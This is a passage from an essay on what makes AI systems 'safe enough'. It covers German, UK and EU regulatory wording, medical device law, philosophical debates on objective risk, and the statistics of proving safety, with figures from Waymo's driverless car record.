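German judges would have good reasons to avoid this result. The regulation also contains the relative clauses, and a permit system for vehicles that could never lawfully have a permit would make little sense. German administrative law generally uses *Gefahr* (danger) for harm that is sufficiently likely, which excludes remote possibilities. There is also a 1978 precedent on a fast breeder nuclear reactor at Kalkar, in which the Federal Constitutional Court held that a demand to exclude every danger with absolute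 certainty would ignore the limits of human knowledge and rule out almost any official approval of technology. The court held that people must accept the uncertainties that remain beyond what "practical reason" can exclude.

So a court would probably read the strict clauses as relative. But Nolte and colleagues warn that it may take court cases to settle the matter, and engineers have to design the car years before a court rules.

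The regulation can also mislead engineers about which safety standard applies. At junctions, it requires a car to stay at least 3 seconds from a collision. A manufacturer that departs from this must carry out a state-of-the-art safety evaluation, and the regulation presumes that following ISO 26262 is enough. But ISO 26262 deals with electronic faults, and a car that pulls out into too small a gap may not have one, so ISO 21448 would be the relevant standard.

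Nolte and colleagues recommend that Germany use the evaluations of its rules, which run until 2030, to remove the contradictions.

### "Acceptably safe" in the UK

Nolte and colleagues found the clearest relative wording in Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Under the act, a vehicle drives itself "safely" if it travels "to an acceptably safe standard", and "legally" if its risk of committing a traffic infraction is acceptably low. Leveson called this kind of definition ridiculous. But the act partly answers her narrower complaint, because it requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles that explains what it will accept. The government cannot authorise any vehicle until both houses of Parliament have approved the statement.

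The statement must aim for automated vehicles that are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for better road safety overall. In June 2026 the UK government published a draft for consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). The draft sets a standard equivalent to careful and competent drivers, which is higher than the average driver's, and calls it "unrealistic" to expect zero collisions. In an earlier government consultation, 56% of respondents favoured the careful and competent standard and 39% opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

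The government rejected a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. British trials will be too small to give statistically significant results for some time, and collision statistics will be available only after the decision to authorise a vehicle. The draft instead lists ten principles about behaviour, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

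The government reasons that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles collectively will be as safe as such drivers. This reasoning is plausible for people, whose abilities are fairly similar, so an examiner can learn a lot from one drive. It is weaker for a learned model, which might handle every situation in a test well and still fail to recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume.

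The sixth principle would help address the case of the fleet that halves deaths among car occupants but doubles them among pedestrians, because under it developers should avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The draft does not specify when an increase is disproportionate, but a doubling would be hard to defend.

The act also contains one strict rule, which lets the government suspend or withdraw an authorisation without the company's agreement if an authorised vehicle "has committed a traffic infraction". A fleet that drives a billion miles a year will certainly commit one, so the government will always have this ground, and the company depends on officials not to use it unreasonably. This is still much better for the company than the literal German wording, which leaves officials no choice.

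The consultation ran until 9 September, and the government plans to put the statement before Parliament in 2027, according to the insurance brokers' association BIBA (2026). Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, reports that the full framework should follow by late 2027. When MPs debated driverless vehicles on 25 November 2026, a minister confirmed that regulators would keep monitoring them on the road. Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*, reports the Institute of the Motor Industry's objection that the draft sets no competence requirements for the people who repair and recalibrate the vehicles. The concern is reasonable because a badly recalibrated camera could make an acceptably safe car dangerous without any change to its model.

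### "Judged to be acceptable" in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies its main safety requirements to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because they belong to products that EU safety law already covers, and others because of how they are used, such as in hiring. The act leaves cars mostly to separate vehicle rules, but its 2024 text lists medical devices among those products, so the chest-scan model would normally be high-risk.

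Article 9(5) requires that the residual risk from each hazard, and the overall residual risk, be "judged to be acceptable". Providers must also eliminate or reduce risks through design "as far as technically feasible". Van Lier and colleagues explain that both requirements are necessary because the risk that remains after people have taken every available measure might still be unacceptable.

The article does not specify who makes this judgment. In practice, the provider (the company that develops the system) judges first. For most of the listed uses, the provider also checks its own compliance, while for many medical devices an independent body reviews the file. Public authorities can intervene later if they disagree.

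The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, much as Guide 51 does, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) point out in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that the EU has never supplied a method for measuring or combining the two. They warn that companies left to choose their own method could engage in "risk hacking", picking whichever calculation makes their system look less risky.

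The chest-scan model misses 2 in 1,000 urgent cases. If 1 scan in 100 is urgent, it misses an urgent case in 2 of every 100,000 scans. At a hospital with 4,000 urgent cases a year, it misses 8 patients a year. All three figures are correct, so a provider who wanted a small number could easily choose the second.

The act also covers harm to fundamental rights, such as discrimination, and some scholars doubt that anyone can quantify this harm. Gasiola and colleagues think assessors can combine probability and severity if they consider severity first, but regard the choice of method as political.

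Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2024), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised an earlier draft that required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". They considered this unworkable if read narrowly, and preferred a test of reasonableness, with guidance from regulators and input from the people affected. The Act's final wording about technical feasibility is somewhat milder, but it doesn't mention cost or require consultation with those people. Kyrychenko and colleagues reviewed more than 40 regulatory documents on AI and found detailed requirements for how risk assessments are structured, but too little guidance on carrying them out.

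Harmonised standards should fill part of the gap, since a company that follows one is legally presumed to comply. In 2023 the European Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for a standard on AI risk management, which they have been drafting as prEN 18228. The request calls for a continuous process aimed at preventing or minimising risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This purpose is narrower than that of the general standard ISO 31000, which defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". A company can meet its own objectives while its product harms other people. A common standard can describe how providers should set and document a limit, but it could hardly set one limit for both hiring software and chest scans.

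An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Article 9, to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month.

### Medical devices in Europe and the United States

A company that sells the chest-scan model must already comply with medical device law. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible". This wording sounds nearly absolute, but the regulation defines it to cover only reductions that do not adversely affect the balance of benefit and risk. The remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits to patients.

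US law requires a "reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective. Under the FDA's rules, a device meets the safety requirement if valid scientific evidence shows that its probable health benefits outweigh its probable risks when it is used as intended. The evidence must also show the absence of "unreasonable risk of illness or injury", which is close to the car industry's wording.

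Both rules are relative, but they require different things once a model's benefits clearly outweigh its risks. Suppose the manufacturer could spend €3 million on a second network that would cut misses from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. The American test does not require the second network, because the benefits already outweigh the risks. The European rule appears to require it, because the network would reduce the risk without reducing the benefit, and the definition does not mention cost. A notice in the 2012 European edition of ISO 14971 drew the same conclusion about the same phrase in an earlier law, and contrasted the phrase with ALARP, which takes cost into account. The European rule would allow 2 misses in 1,000 if the manufacturer could avoid the extra miss only by flagging so many scans that urgent patients waited longer.

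Many AI devices instead reach the American market after the manufacturer shows that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. In 2018 the FDA created a category for software that alerts specialists to urgent scans, so the manufacturer of a new chest-scan model could probably use an existing product as the baseline. If that product missed 5 urgent cases in 1,000, a model that missed 2 would compare well.

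The remote clinic's model misses 50 urgent cases in 1,000. If the manufacturer sought approval for clinics where scans otherwise wait a week, the model might well count as safe under the American test, because its benefits there outweigh its risks. European law also weighs benefits against risks, but it requires the manufacturer to reduce risk as far as possible. The city hospital's model misses 2 cases in 1,000, so the manufacturer would not have met this requirement unless it had a good technical reason for the difference, such as the clinic's older scanner.

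## Whether safety can be objective when knowledge is incomplete

The chest-scan example has so far assumed that we know the model's true miss rate, exactly 2 in 1,000 urgent cases. In practice, a hospital would know only that the model missed 2 of the 1,000 urgent cases in some test, and would have to estimate the miss rate for other patients. Because a risk can differ from anyone's estimate of it, Möller concluded in 2005 that a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable.

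### Möller's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. In any real system of people and technology, every figure for risk is an estimate.
2. Every estimate carries some epistemic uncertainty.
3. An account of safety has to include that uncertainty, so a low estimated risk is not enough.
4. Nobody can remove the uncertainty completely, so a strictly objective concept of safety is unattainable. The nearest substitute is an intersubjective one.

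According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), engineers can treat a component's failure rate as known if they have long, well-documented experience with the component, although they still cannot be sure the rate is exactly right. They cannot do this for a new component. Most learned models are new, and developers often replace them before anyone has gathered such experience.

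Objective probability, as usually defined, also cannot be observed directly. Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2018), in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary*, define a frequentist probability as the fraction of times an event would occur if the situation were repeated forever. They add that such probabilities are "in general unknown and must be estimated".

When records are missing, engineers ask experts. Möller calls the experts' answers subjective estimates of objective probabilities. An expert who expects a new valve to fail once in 10,000 uses is estimating a real frequency and may be wrong. Risk analysts normally want the best judgement of the whole expert community rather than one person's opinion, which makes the result intersubjective.

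Möller supports the third step with an example of two walks through a jungle. On the first, you reach an old wooden bridge that looks unsafe, but local villagers have told you that the chance of such a bridge breaking is less than 1 in 10,000. On the second, scientists travelling with you examine a bridge carefully and put the chance at 1 in 5,000. Although this figure is at least twice as high, Möller thinks you could reasonably prefer the second bridge on grounds of safety, because you know so much more about it. A hospital faces a similar choice between a model advertised as missing 1 case in 1,000 and one that independent radiologists have tested thoroughly and found to miss 2 in 1,000.

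One can accept the preference and still doubt the third step. The scientists only looked at their bridge, so its planks are as rotten as before. It seems more natural to say that the inspection made crossing a better-informed choice than that it made the bridge safer. Hansson's description of uncertainty reduction fits this reading. Strictly speaking, it is a goal about knowledge, but choosing the less uncertain option keeps the possible risk within narrower bounds.

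If uncertainty is part of what "safe" means, then safety depends on knowledge by definition, and the same bridge can be safe for the scientists and unsafe for a traveller who knows nothing about it. If uncertainty is only a reason for caution, then the bridge's safety is a fact about the bridge, though Möller's argument shows that people cannot know this fact exactly.

### True risk and measured risk

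There can be a fact about how often a model will fail even if nobody can know it exactly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference between facts and knowledge with a grass snake. People who do not know whether the snake is poisonous are uncertain, but they run no risk of being poisoned, because the species has no poison.

Machine learning has separate symbols for the fact and the estimate. Varshney and Alemzadeh define the true risk of a model $h$ as its expected loss:

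$R(h) = \iint p(x, y)\, L(h(x), y)\, dx\, dy$

For the hospital, $x$ is a scan, $y$ is its correct label and $h(x)$ is the label the model gives it. The loss $L$ measures how bad the model's answer is, and $p$ describes how common each combination of scan and label is among the patients the model will be used on. The formula weights the loss in each possible case by how common the case is, and adds up the results.

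Nobody can compute this, because nobody knows $p$. Developers instead compute the empirical risk, which is the average loss over $m$ examples:

$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$

Suppose the loss is 1 for a missed urgent case and 0 otherwise. If a test of 100,000 scans includes 1,000 urgent ones and the model misses 2, the empirical risk is 2/100,000, or 0.00002. (Real loss functions often measure only the distance between the prediction and the right answer. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that this need not match the harm to a person.)

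For given patients and a given scanner, the true risk $R(h)$ has a value that does not depend on what the hospital believes. Without those details, the question "How often does the model fail?" has no single answer, because each hospital has its own $p$. The claim that there is no fact about the risk is therefore correct only when the question is incomplete in this way.

Möller's argument therefore supports the claim about knowledge, but not the claim that there is no fact about whether something is safe. Möller has since written that there may well be an objective fact about whether climbing K2 is safe, even though people's ideas about the mountain affect how they prepare and so how safe they are.

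Distribution shift, rare conditions and small numbers of patients can each make a measured failure rate differ from the true risk. A larger test does not help under distribution shift, because the average converges to the failure rate on the test distribution, which may differ from the rate in use. The hospital cannot learn how often the model fails with the new scanner by adding more scans from the old one. Statisticians can sometimes correct for the shift by reweighting the examples, but only if they know something about both distributions.

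When the examples include no cases of a rare condition, the model relies on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into its design. The true risk, $R(h)$, includes such cases but gives them very little weight. If a condition affects 1 patient in 10 million and the model misses it every time, $R(h)$ rises by 0.0000001, or half a percent of 0.00002. A developer who minimised $R(h)$ perfectly would have little reason to care about those patients.

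A small clinic's own record can also differ widely from the true rate. If it sees 50 urgent patients a year, a single miss makes that year's rate 20 in 1,000, ten times the true rate. Varshney and Alemzadeh count this as uncertainty that matters for safety, but it is mostly aleatoric, since a clinic that knew $p$ exactly still couldn't predict which year would have a miss.

### When the average is a poor guide

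Small numbers are also a problem for expected harm itself. Its defenders argue that minimising expected harm minimises actual harm in the long run, because the average result of many independent repetitions approaches the expected value (the law of large numbers). Möller asks what happens when there are too few repetitions for this argument to apply.

In Möller's thought experiment, a society must choose between two heart medicines:

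| | Possible outcomes | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine A | A 0.00001 chance that 1,000,000 people die, otherwise none | 10 |
| Medicine B | A 0.5 chance that 30 people die, otherwise none | 15 |

If risk is the same as expected harm, medicine A is less risky than medicine B. Möller thinks it is not at all clear that A is less risky, since A could kill a million people and B can never kill more than 30.

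A society would need to make the same choice about 69,000 times before A had an even chance of causing its disaster. By then, B would have killed about a million people. The long-run case for A is therefore good for a society that expects to make tens of thousands of such choices, but most societies will make this one only once.

The probabilities in this example are exact, so it is an objection to measuring risk by expected harm, not to objectivity. An objective rule could also limit the worst outcome. In practice, though, the probabilities would be estimates, which weakens the case for A. If the chance of the disaster is really 2 in 100,000 instead of 1, A's expected deaths double to 20 and B becomes the better choice even by expected harm. Hardly any test could distinguish between those two chances. B's expected deaths would reach 20 only if its chance of causing deaths were 67% instead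 of 50%, and a moderate amount of experience would reveal an error that large.

### Four ways to allow for ignorance

Varshney and Alemzadeh look for machine learning equivalents of four strategies from safety engineering, following Möller and Hansson's classification. They do not try to remove epistemic uncertainty completely.

Inherently safe design removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by building an airship without hydrogen. The proposed equivalent in machine learning is a model that people can read and that uses only features causally related to the outcome. Varshney and a team at IBM built a model to predict which employees would resign. Because they had insisted on readable rules, they noticed that the data reflected contracts that required some staff to stay for a fixed period after IBM bought their company. That pattern would not hold in future, so a model that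 relied on it would have failed without warning.

An explanation added to an unreadable model afterwards does not count, because it is not the rule the model uses. The equivalence is loose, because leaving out hydrogen prevents a hydrogen fire whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a readable model helps only if someone reads it and spots the problem. A readable model may also be less accurate on standard tests, as Varshney and Alemzadeh accept.

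Safety reserves are the extra strength that engineers build into a bridge. For a model, let $\theta$ stand for whatever the developers are unsure about, such as which scanner the hospital will use. $R(h, \theta)$ is the risk of model $h$ in that situation, and $R^*(\theta)$ is the risk of the best model anyone could have chosen if they had known $\theta$. The developers then choose the $h$ that minimises

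$\max_{\theta} \left( R(h, \theta) - R^*(\theta) \right)$

In other words, they look for the model whose worst shortfall is smallest. There is also a version that divides the two risks instead of subtracting them. Suppose the hospital can choose between two models, with these numbers of misses per 1,000 urgent cases:

| | Old scanner | New scanner | Worst shortfall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 2 | 5 | |
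| Model A | 2 | 20 | 15 |
| Model B | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Model A does better than model B in any test on the old scanner, but the formula selects model B. The hospital can use the formula without knowing how likely a new scanner is, which is an advantage when nobody knows. However, model B still misses 6 cases with the new scanner, and the hospital accepts at most 5, so the formula can select the better model even when that model is not relatively safe. The maximum also covers only the situations that someone has thought to include in $\theta$, so the formula would have selected model A if nobody had considered a change of scanner.

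(Varshney and Alemzadeh also propose a reserve for fairness, in which the risk to a protected group may be at most 5/4 of the risk to everyone else. This resembles the limits on risk to particular groups that Koopman and Widen want for cars.)

"Safe fail" means that a system remains safe when it stops working, like a train that brakes if the driver lets go of the handle. For a model, this means declining to make a prediction, which is called the reject option. Many classifiers treat a case as doubtful if it is close to the boundary between two labels. That works where there are plenty of examples, because the boundary runs through the cases that are hard to tell apart. Where there are no examples, the boundary's position depends on inductive bias, so a case far from it can look certain without any data to support that. Varshney and Alemzadeh therefore recommend sending every rare combination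 of features to a person, however confident the model is. At IBM, one such case was an employee in Australia who had gone 17 years without a promotion. In a car there is no time to ask a person, so the system can only stop in some reasonable way.

Procedural safeguards are measures outside the model, such as audits, training and warnings. Varshney and Alemzadeh also include software that guides non-specialists in setting up a model, and open data that outsiders can check. For surgical robots, they suggest simulating rare events, such as a control failure or a wrong command from a novice, to see whether the system still makes safe decisions.

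Developers can measure only some of the uncertainty that incomplete knowledge causes in a deep neural network's predictions. A common method is to train several networks from different random starting points and measure how much their outputs differ for the same scan. Networks trained this way can differ greatly, as the 2026 study of ten networks per dataset found for certified robustness. Disagreement is a useful warning, but agreement is weaker evidence because the networks all learned from the same examples and may share the same gaps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar problem with safety valves. Three valves that each fail 1 time in 1,000 do not have a one-in-a-billion chance of failing together if they are in the same factory hall, because one fire can destroy all three.

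### Whether probability already covers ignorance

Bayesians would say that Möller counts ignorance twice, because a probability already reflects it. On their view, a rational person gives every possible outcome a probability, which measures how strongly that person expects it, and revises the probability as evidence comes in.

Probability can explain the jungle bridges quite well. Suppose you think there is a 1% chance that the villagers are badly mistaken, and that if they are, their bridge would break 1 time in 100. Your overall probability that it breaks is then 0.99 × 1/10,000 + 0.01 × 1/100 ≈ 1/5,000, the same as the scientists' figure. If you trust the villagers any less, and trust the scientists completely, the scientists' bridge is safer on probability alone. So the example does not prove that uncertainty is a separate part of safety.

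The 1% figure is hard to justify. With 5% the answer would be about 1 in 1,700, and you have no evidence in the jungle for choosing one over the other. Varshney and Alemzadeh are aware of the Bayesian position but still distinguish risk from uncertainty. Some theorists prefer to give a range, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000", and others attach a degree of reliability to each possible probability. They have not agreed on a measure, and Möller suspects that a general measure of what people do not know may be unattainable, even in theory.

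Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that nobody could be a Bayesian all the time. A strict Bayesian never fully believes anything outside logic and has to keep track of a vast number of connected probabilities. People instead treat most things as settled and reopen a question when the stakes rise. Hansson imagines checking a revolver and concluding that it is empty. If someone then pointed it at Hansson's head and asked to pull the trigger, it would be reasonable to refuse.

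A Bayesian could reply that the probability of a bullet was never zero, and that even a tiny chance of death is enough reason to refuse. This describes an ideal reasoner well enough, but Hansson is more interested in engineers, who question a few parts of a design at a time and take the rest for granted because they could not work otherwise. The hospital staff also took the scanner for granted, and their assumption was wrong.

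Unforeseen failures are harder for the Bayesian to handle. According to Hansson, the dangers that structural engineers use safety factors to guard against include unknown ways of failing and human error in the design. It is hard to see how a calculation could account for the possibility that it is itself wrong. A Bayesian can assign some probability to unforeseen failures, but has little basis for deciding how much, or how severe those failures would be.

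For people outside the field, the chance that the experts' analysis is wrong can be the largest part of the risk. Suppose a carmaker's analysis shows one death per billion hours, and a passenger thinks there is a 1% chance that the analysis contains a serious mistake and the true rate is one per million hours. The passenger's overall estimate is then about 11 deaths per billion hours, 10 of them from the possible mistake. Hansson does not think such a passenger is irrational, since experts have been wrong before.

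The Bayesian view would not make safety objective, because its probabilities are degrees of belief and two rational people can assign different risks to the same bridge. Their estimates will usually converge if they share enough evidence, but agreement among well-informed people is close to what Möller means by intersubjective safety, rather than objective safety.

### Aven's reply

Terje Aven, a risk scientist who led the work on the Society for Risk Analysis glossary, keeps the definition that Möller rejected. Aven and colleagues define safety as "the antonym of risk", the wording that Transportstyrelsen reproduces, but avoid Möller's objection by defining "risk" more broadly. One of their definitions of risk is the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainties. Under this definition, an engineer who knows less about a system faces more risk, and the system is less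 safe.

The glossary treats expected harm as only one way to describe risk. Another description has three parts, $(C', Q, K)$. $C'$ is a set of specified consequences, $Q$ is a measure of uncertainty about them, usually a probability, and $K$ is the background knowledge that $C'$ and $Q$ are based on, including a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. For the villagers' bridge, $Q$ is below 1 in 10,000 and $K$ is hearsay. For the other bridge, $Q$ is 1 in 5,000 and $K$ is a careful inspection. This description includes the knowledge behind each probability, but it does not rank the bridges, so someone still has to decide whether better knowledge makes up for a higher probability.

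Aven and Ylönen (2025) discuss such judgements in a recorded interview. Aven cites commercial flying, which has had roughly 0.1 to 0.5 deaths per million flights in recent years. Calling flying safe depends on both this low number and the strong knowledge behind it, and someone has to judge that past flights are relevant to future ones. Where knowledge is weaker, Aven would still describe the risk, but he would say something like "not likely, less than 1%, and the evidence is relatively weak" and then give the evidence. The hospital could have written that more than 5 misses in 1,000 were unlikely, and that it had strong evidence for the old scanner and none for any other. Readers would then have known what to check when the new scanner arrived.

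(Aven also warns against dwelling on surprises, because people who think constantly about what might go wrong would never do anything useful.)

Möller accepts that safety is more plausibly the opposite of risk if risk includes uncertainty, so much of this dispute is about how to define risk. The dispute still has practical consequences because companies usually report risk as a rate or as expected harm, and a reader who treats a low figure as proof of safety makes the mistake Möller described.

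Aven agrees that descriptions of risk are subjective or intersubjective, because an analyst bases them on some body of knowledge, but does not conclude that risk itself depends on anyone's judgement. If a risk is an event that may happen, it can exist whether or not anyone has described it.

### Which harms count

Many risk analysts think of risk as an ordinary scientific quantity, like a person's height, which can be measured even though deciding whether someone is tall enough for basketball takes a further judgement. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* defines AI safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI. It similarly treats the likelihood and severity of harm as objective and the judgement of acceptability as subjective.

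Möller argues that values enter much earlier. A death is worse than a broken leg, but science cannot determine how many broken legs are as bad as one death, and without such a number nobody can add the two into one expected harm. Hansson (2005) finds a value judgment in the word "risk" itself, since a tourist speaks of the "risk" of rain while a farmer in a drought speaks of the "chance" of it. This is true but not much of a problem for medicine, where nobody wants a missed blood clot.

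Möller compares flying with driving between two cities. Good records show that serious harm is less common when flying. But suppose that a significant share of single-car crashes are suicides, while almost no air accidents are. If analysts leave out the suicides, the figure for driving falls, and driving might turn out to be safer. Even if everyone knows exactly which deaths were suicides, further measurement cannot settle whether to count them. Möller thinks it would be wrong to count them, because people's ability to kill themselves with a car seems irrelevant to which means of transport is safest.

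Hansson notes that people hold bridge designers responsible if a bridge collapses, but traditionally not if someone jumps from it, and says that anyone who claims that something is safe has to answer the question "safe against what?"

The choice to count or exclude suicides could decide whether the imaginary driverless fleet passes a test of positive risk balance. The fleet kills 8 people a year, and human drivers would kill 11. If 4 of those 11 deaths were suicides and a regulator excluded them, the baseline would be 7 and the fleet would fail. The company might object that its cars prevent those deaths too, but whether a comparison of safety should count that is the same value judgement.

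Someone who regards risk as a scientific quantity can reasonably reply that the regulator uses values to decide which deaths to count, but once that is decided, the number is a fact. Möller discusses a similar case, the body mass index. Doctors consider a high index bad, but anyone can calculate it from height and weight without sharing that view. Möller thinks risk is different because working out the figure itself involves evaluation, and compares it to concepts like courage and cruelty, which both describe and evaluate.

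The objective and subjective views of safety each seem partly right about a learned model. A hospital can measure how many urgent cases the model misses per 1,000 without agreeing on any values, just as it can measure body mass index. Calling the model "safe" is more like calling a person "courageous", because someone had to decide that missed urgent cases were the harm that mattered, rather than, say, the extra wait for everyone else.

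Values also affect how much evidence people demand. Suppose a hospital tests a model on 1,000 urgent cases and it misses 6, when the limit is 5. A model exactly at the limit would miss 6 or more about 38% of the time. A scientist might say the test has not shown that the model is over the limit, while a safety officer might say it has not shown that the model is within it. Both are right, and the hospital has to decide who carries the burden of proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that science normally takes more care to avoid false alarms than missed effects, but that the balance shifts when a mistake has practical consequences. If an aircraft engine might have a serious defect, it is better to delay the flight, even if the engine turns out to be fine.

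Institutions often try to contain these values by separating risk assessment, done by scientists, from risk management, the decision about what to accept. Vareman argues in a thesis on risk analysis that being explicit about scientific uncertainty matters more than keeping the two sets of values apart. The hospital's test supports this. Readers can apply their own burden of proof to a report of "6 misses in 1,000 urgent cases", whereas a report of "no significant excess over the limit" already depends on the burden of proof its writer chose.

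### Whether there is any fact beyond social judgement

Some social scientists hold that risk is only what people judge it to be. Aven and Ylönen discuss the sociologist Ulrich Beck, who wrote that risks and perceptions of risk are "one and the same". Aven answers that this does not make sense, because people's likes and fears can affect how they perceive a risk but do not belong in a scientific account of the risk.

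With the new scanner, the staff all believed that the model was within its limit, but it was missing 20 urgent cases in 1,000. This is a counterexample to the view that risk is only what people perceive, because that view implies that the staff could not have been wrong and that the risk to patients did not change until someone counted the misses.

Möller points out that "socially constructed" can mean several things. Money could not exist without a society that used it, whereas quarks could, even though people needed centuries of organised science to form the concept. Risk seems closer to quarks. It took a lot of shared history for people to think in terms of failure rates, but bridges collapsed before anyone calculated how often. Even if risk were like money, it would still be real, since there are facts about how much money someone has. Bias in an estimate also does not show that there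 is nothing to estimate. Political pressure may distort a country's figures for its oil reserves without changing how much oil is in the ground.

A milder version of the view is much more plausible. Aven accepts that risk assessment results are social constructions in the sense that social factors influence them, and that scientific procedures can reduce this influence but not remove it.

In machine learning, that influence can extend to how an error is defined. The true risk $R(h)$ compares the model's answer with the correct label $y$, but for the chest scans the correct label is whatever the radiologists said. If only two of three radiologists call a scan urgent, someone has to decide whether a model that disagrees with the majority has made a mistake. Another hospital might require all three to agree, and the same model would then have a different $R(h)$ on the same scans. Whether a patient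 dies while waiting doesn't depend on such a convention, so the hospital can check its labels against what later happened to the patients, at least those it was able to follow up.

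## How much evidence shows that a model is safe enough

A hospital that accepts at most 5 missed cases in 1,000 has to test whether its chest-scan model meets that limit. Suppose the model misses 2 of 1,000 urgent cases in a test. A model whose true miss rate was exactly 5 in 1,000 would do at least this well about one time in eight, so the result doesn't establish that the hospital's model is within the limit.

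Statisticians allow for luck by calculating an upper bound on the failure rate. The usual 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a result at least this good would occur only 5% of the time. For 2 misses in 1,000 urgent cases, it is about 6.3 in 1,000. This is above the limit of 5 in 1,000, so the test does not show that the model is safe enough. With 2 misses in 1,260 urgent cases, the bound would be just below the limit. If 1 scan in 100 is urgent, the hospital would need about 126,000 labelled scans to get 1,260 urgent cases.

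### The rule of three

The bound is easiest to work out when a test produces no failures. If each trial fails with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

$(1-p)^n = 0.05$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

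$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$

By the rule of three, $n$ cases without a miss give 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most about $3/n$. After 1,000 urgent cases without a miss, the hospital can be 95% confident that the miss rate is at most 3 in 1,000, and 600 such cases would be enough for its limit of 5 in 1,000. The new doctor on the night shift, who has perhaps seen the model handle 30 urgent cases correctly, can only rule out a miss rate above 10%. The bound shrinks as $n$ grows but never reaches zero, so no record without misses can establish absolute safety.

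The rule works only if the trials are independent and resemble the cases the model will later handle. For example, a thousand scans of one patient would not count as a thousand independent trials.

### Miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile is a trial, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

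The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a fatality rate of 1.10 for 2025, which makes the test distance about 272 million miles. The distance increases as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* estimates a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the distance to about 294 million miles.

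These distances are minimums, because they require a perfect record. A single death would raise the 272 million miles to about 431 million.

(The blog Driverless Future objected that the sum should use fatal crashes instead of deaths, since one crash can kill several people. With its figures of 35,091 deaths in 32,166 crashes, the distance grows by 9%. But a fleet's record includes every crash that one of its cars is in, and many fatal crashes involve two or more vehicles. Counting vehicles on the human side as well would shorten the distance.)

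Kalra and Paddock also asked how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than people. Let $\lambda_0$ be the human death rate per mile and $\lambda_1$ the lower rate of the cars. For 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test detects the difference, the distance is

$n = \lambda_1 \left( \frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda_1} \right)^2$

If $\lambda_0$ is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and $\lambda_1$ is 20% lower, the required distance is about 11 billion miles, which would take the fleet of 100 cars some 500 years. Just estimating a rate near 1.09 to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, over which about 96 deaths would be expected. They concluded that developers cannot prove safety by test-driving alone.

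That conclusion depends heavily on the size of the improvement. Suppose the cars' true death rate were 80% below the 2025 rate. Human drivers would be expected to kill about 6.3 people in 572 million miles. Over the same distance, the cars would have an 87% chance of killing at most 2, few enough to show that they were safer. Fleets have also grown. The robotaxi company Waymo had driven over 220 million miles by March 2026 (Quartz, 2026) and 271 million by June. Its cars covered roughly 50 million miles in those three months, more than twice what RAND's fleet would drive in a year.

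### The record of driverless cars

Waymo publishes its mileage and compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta:

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
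| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

(The counts follow from Waymo's published reductions. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exactly known, so they are somewhat too narrow.)

The human figures come from police reports and mileage records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Location matters a lot, since the human benchmark for injury crashes is 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, because it has no hourly figures for human mileage.

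*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, used the same approach on 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. It found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%).

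An independent study by IIHS, a safety institute funded by American insurers, found a similar effect. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the cars had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police.

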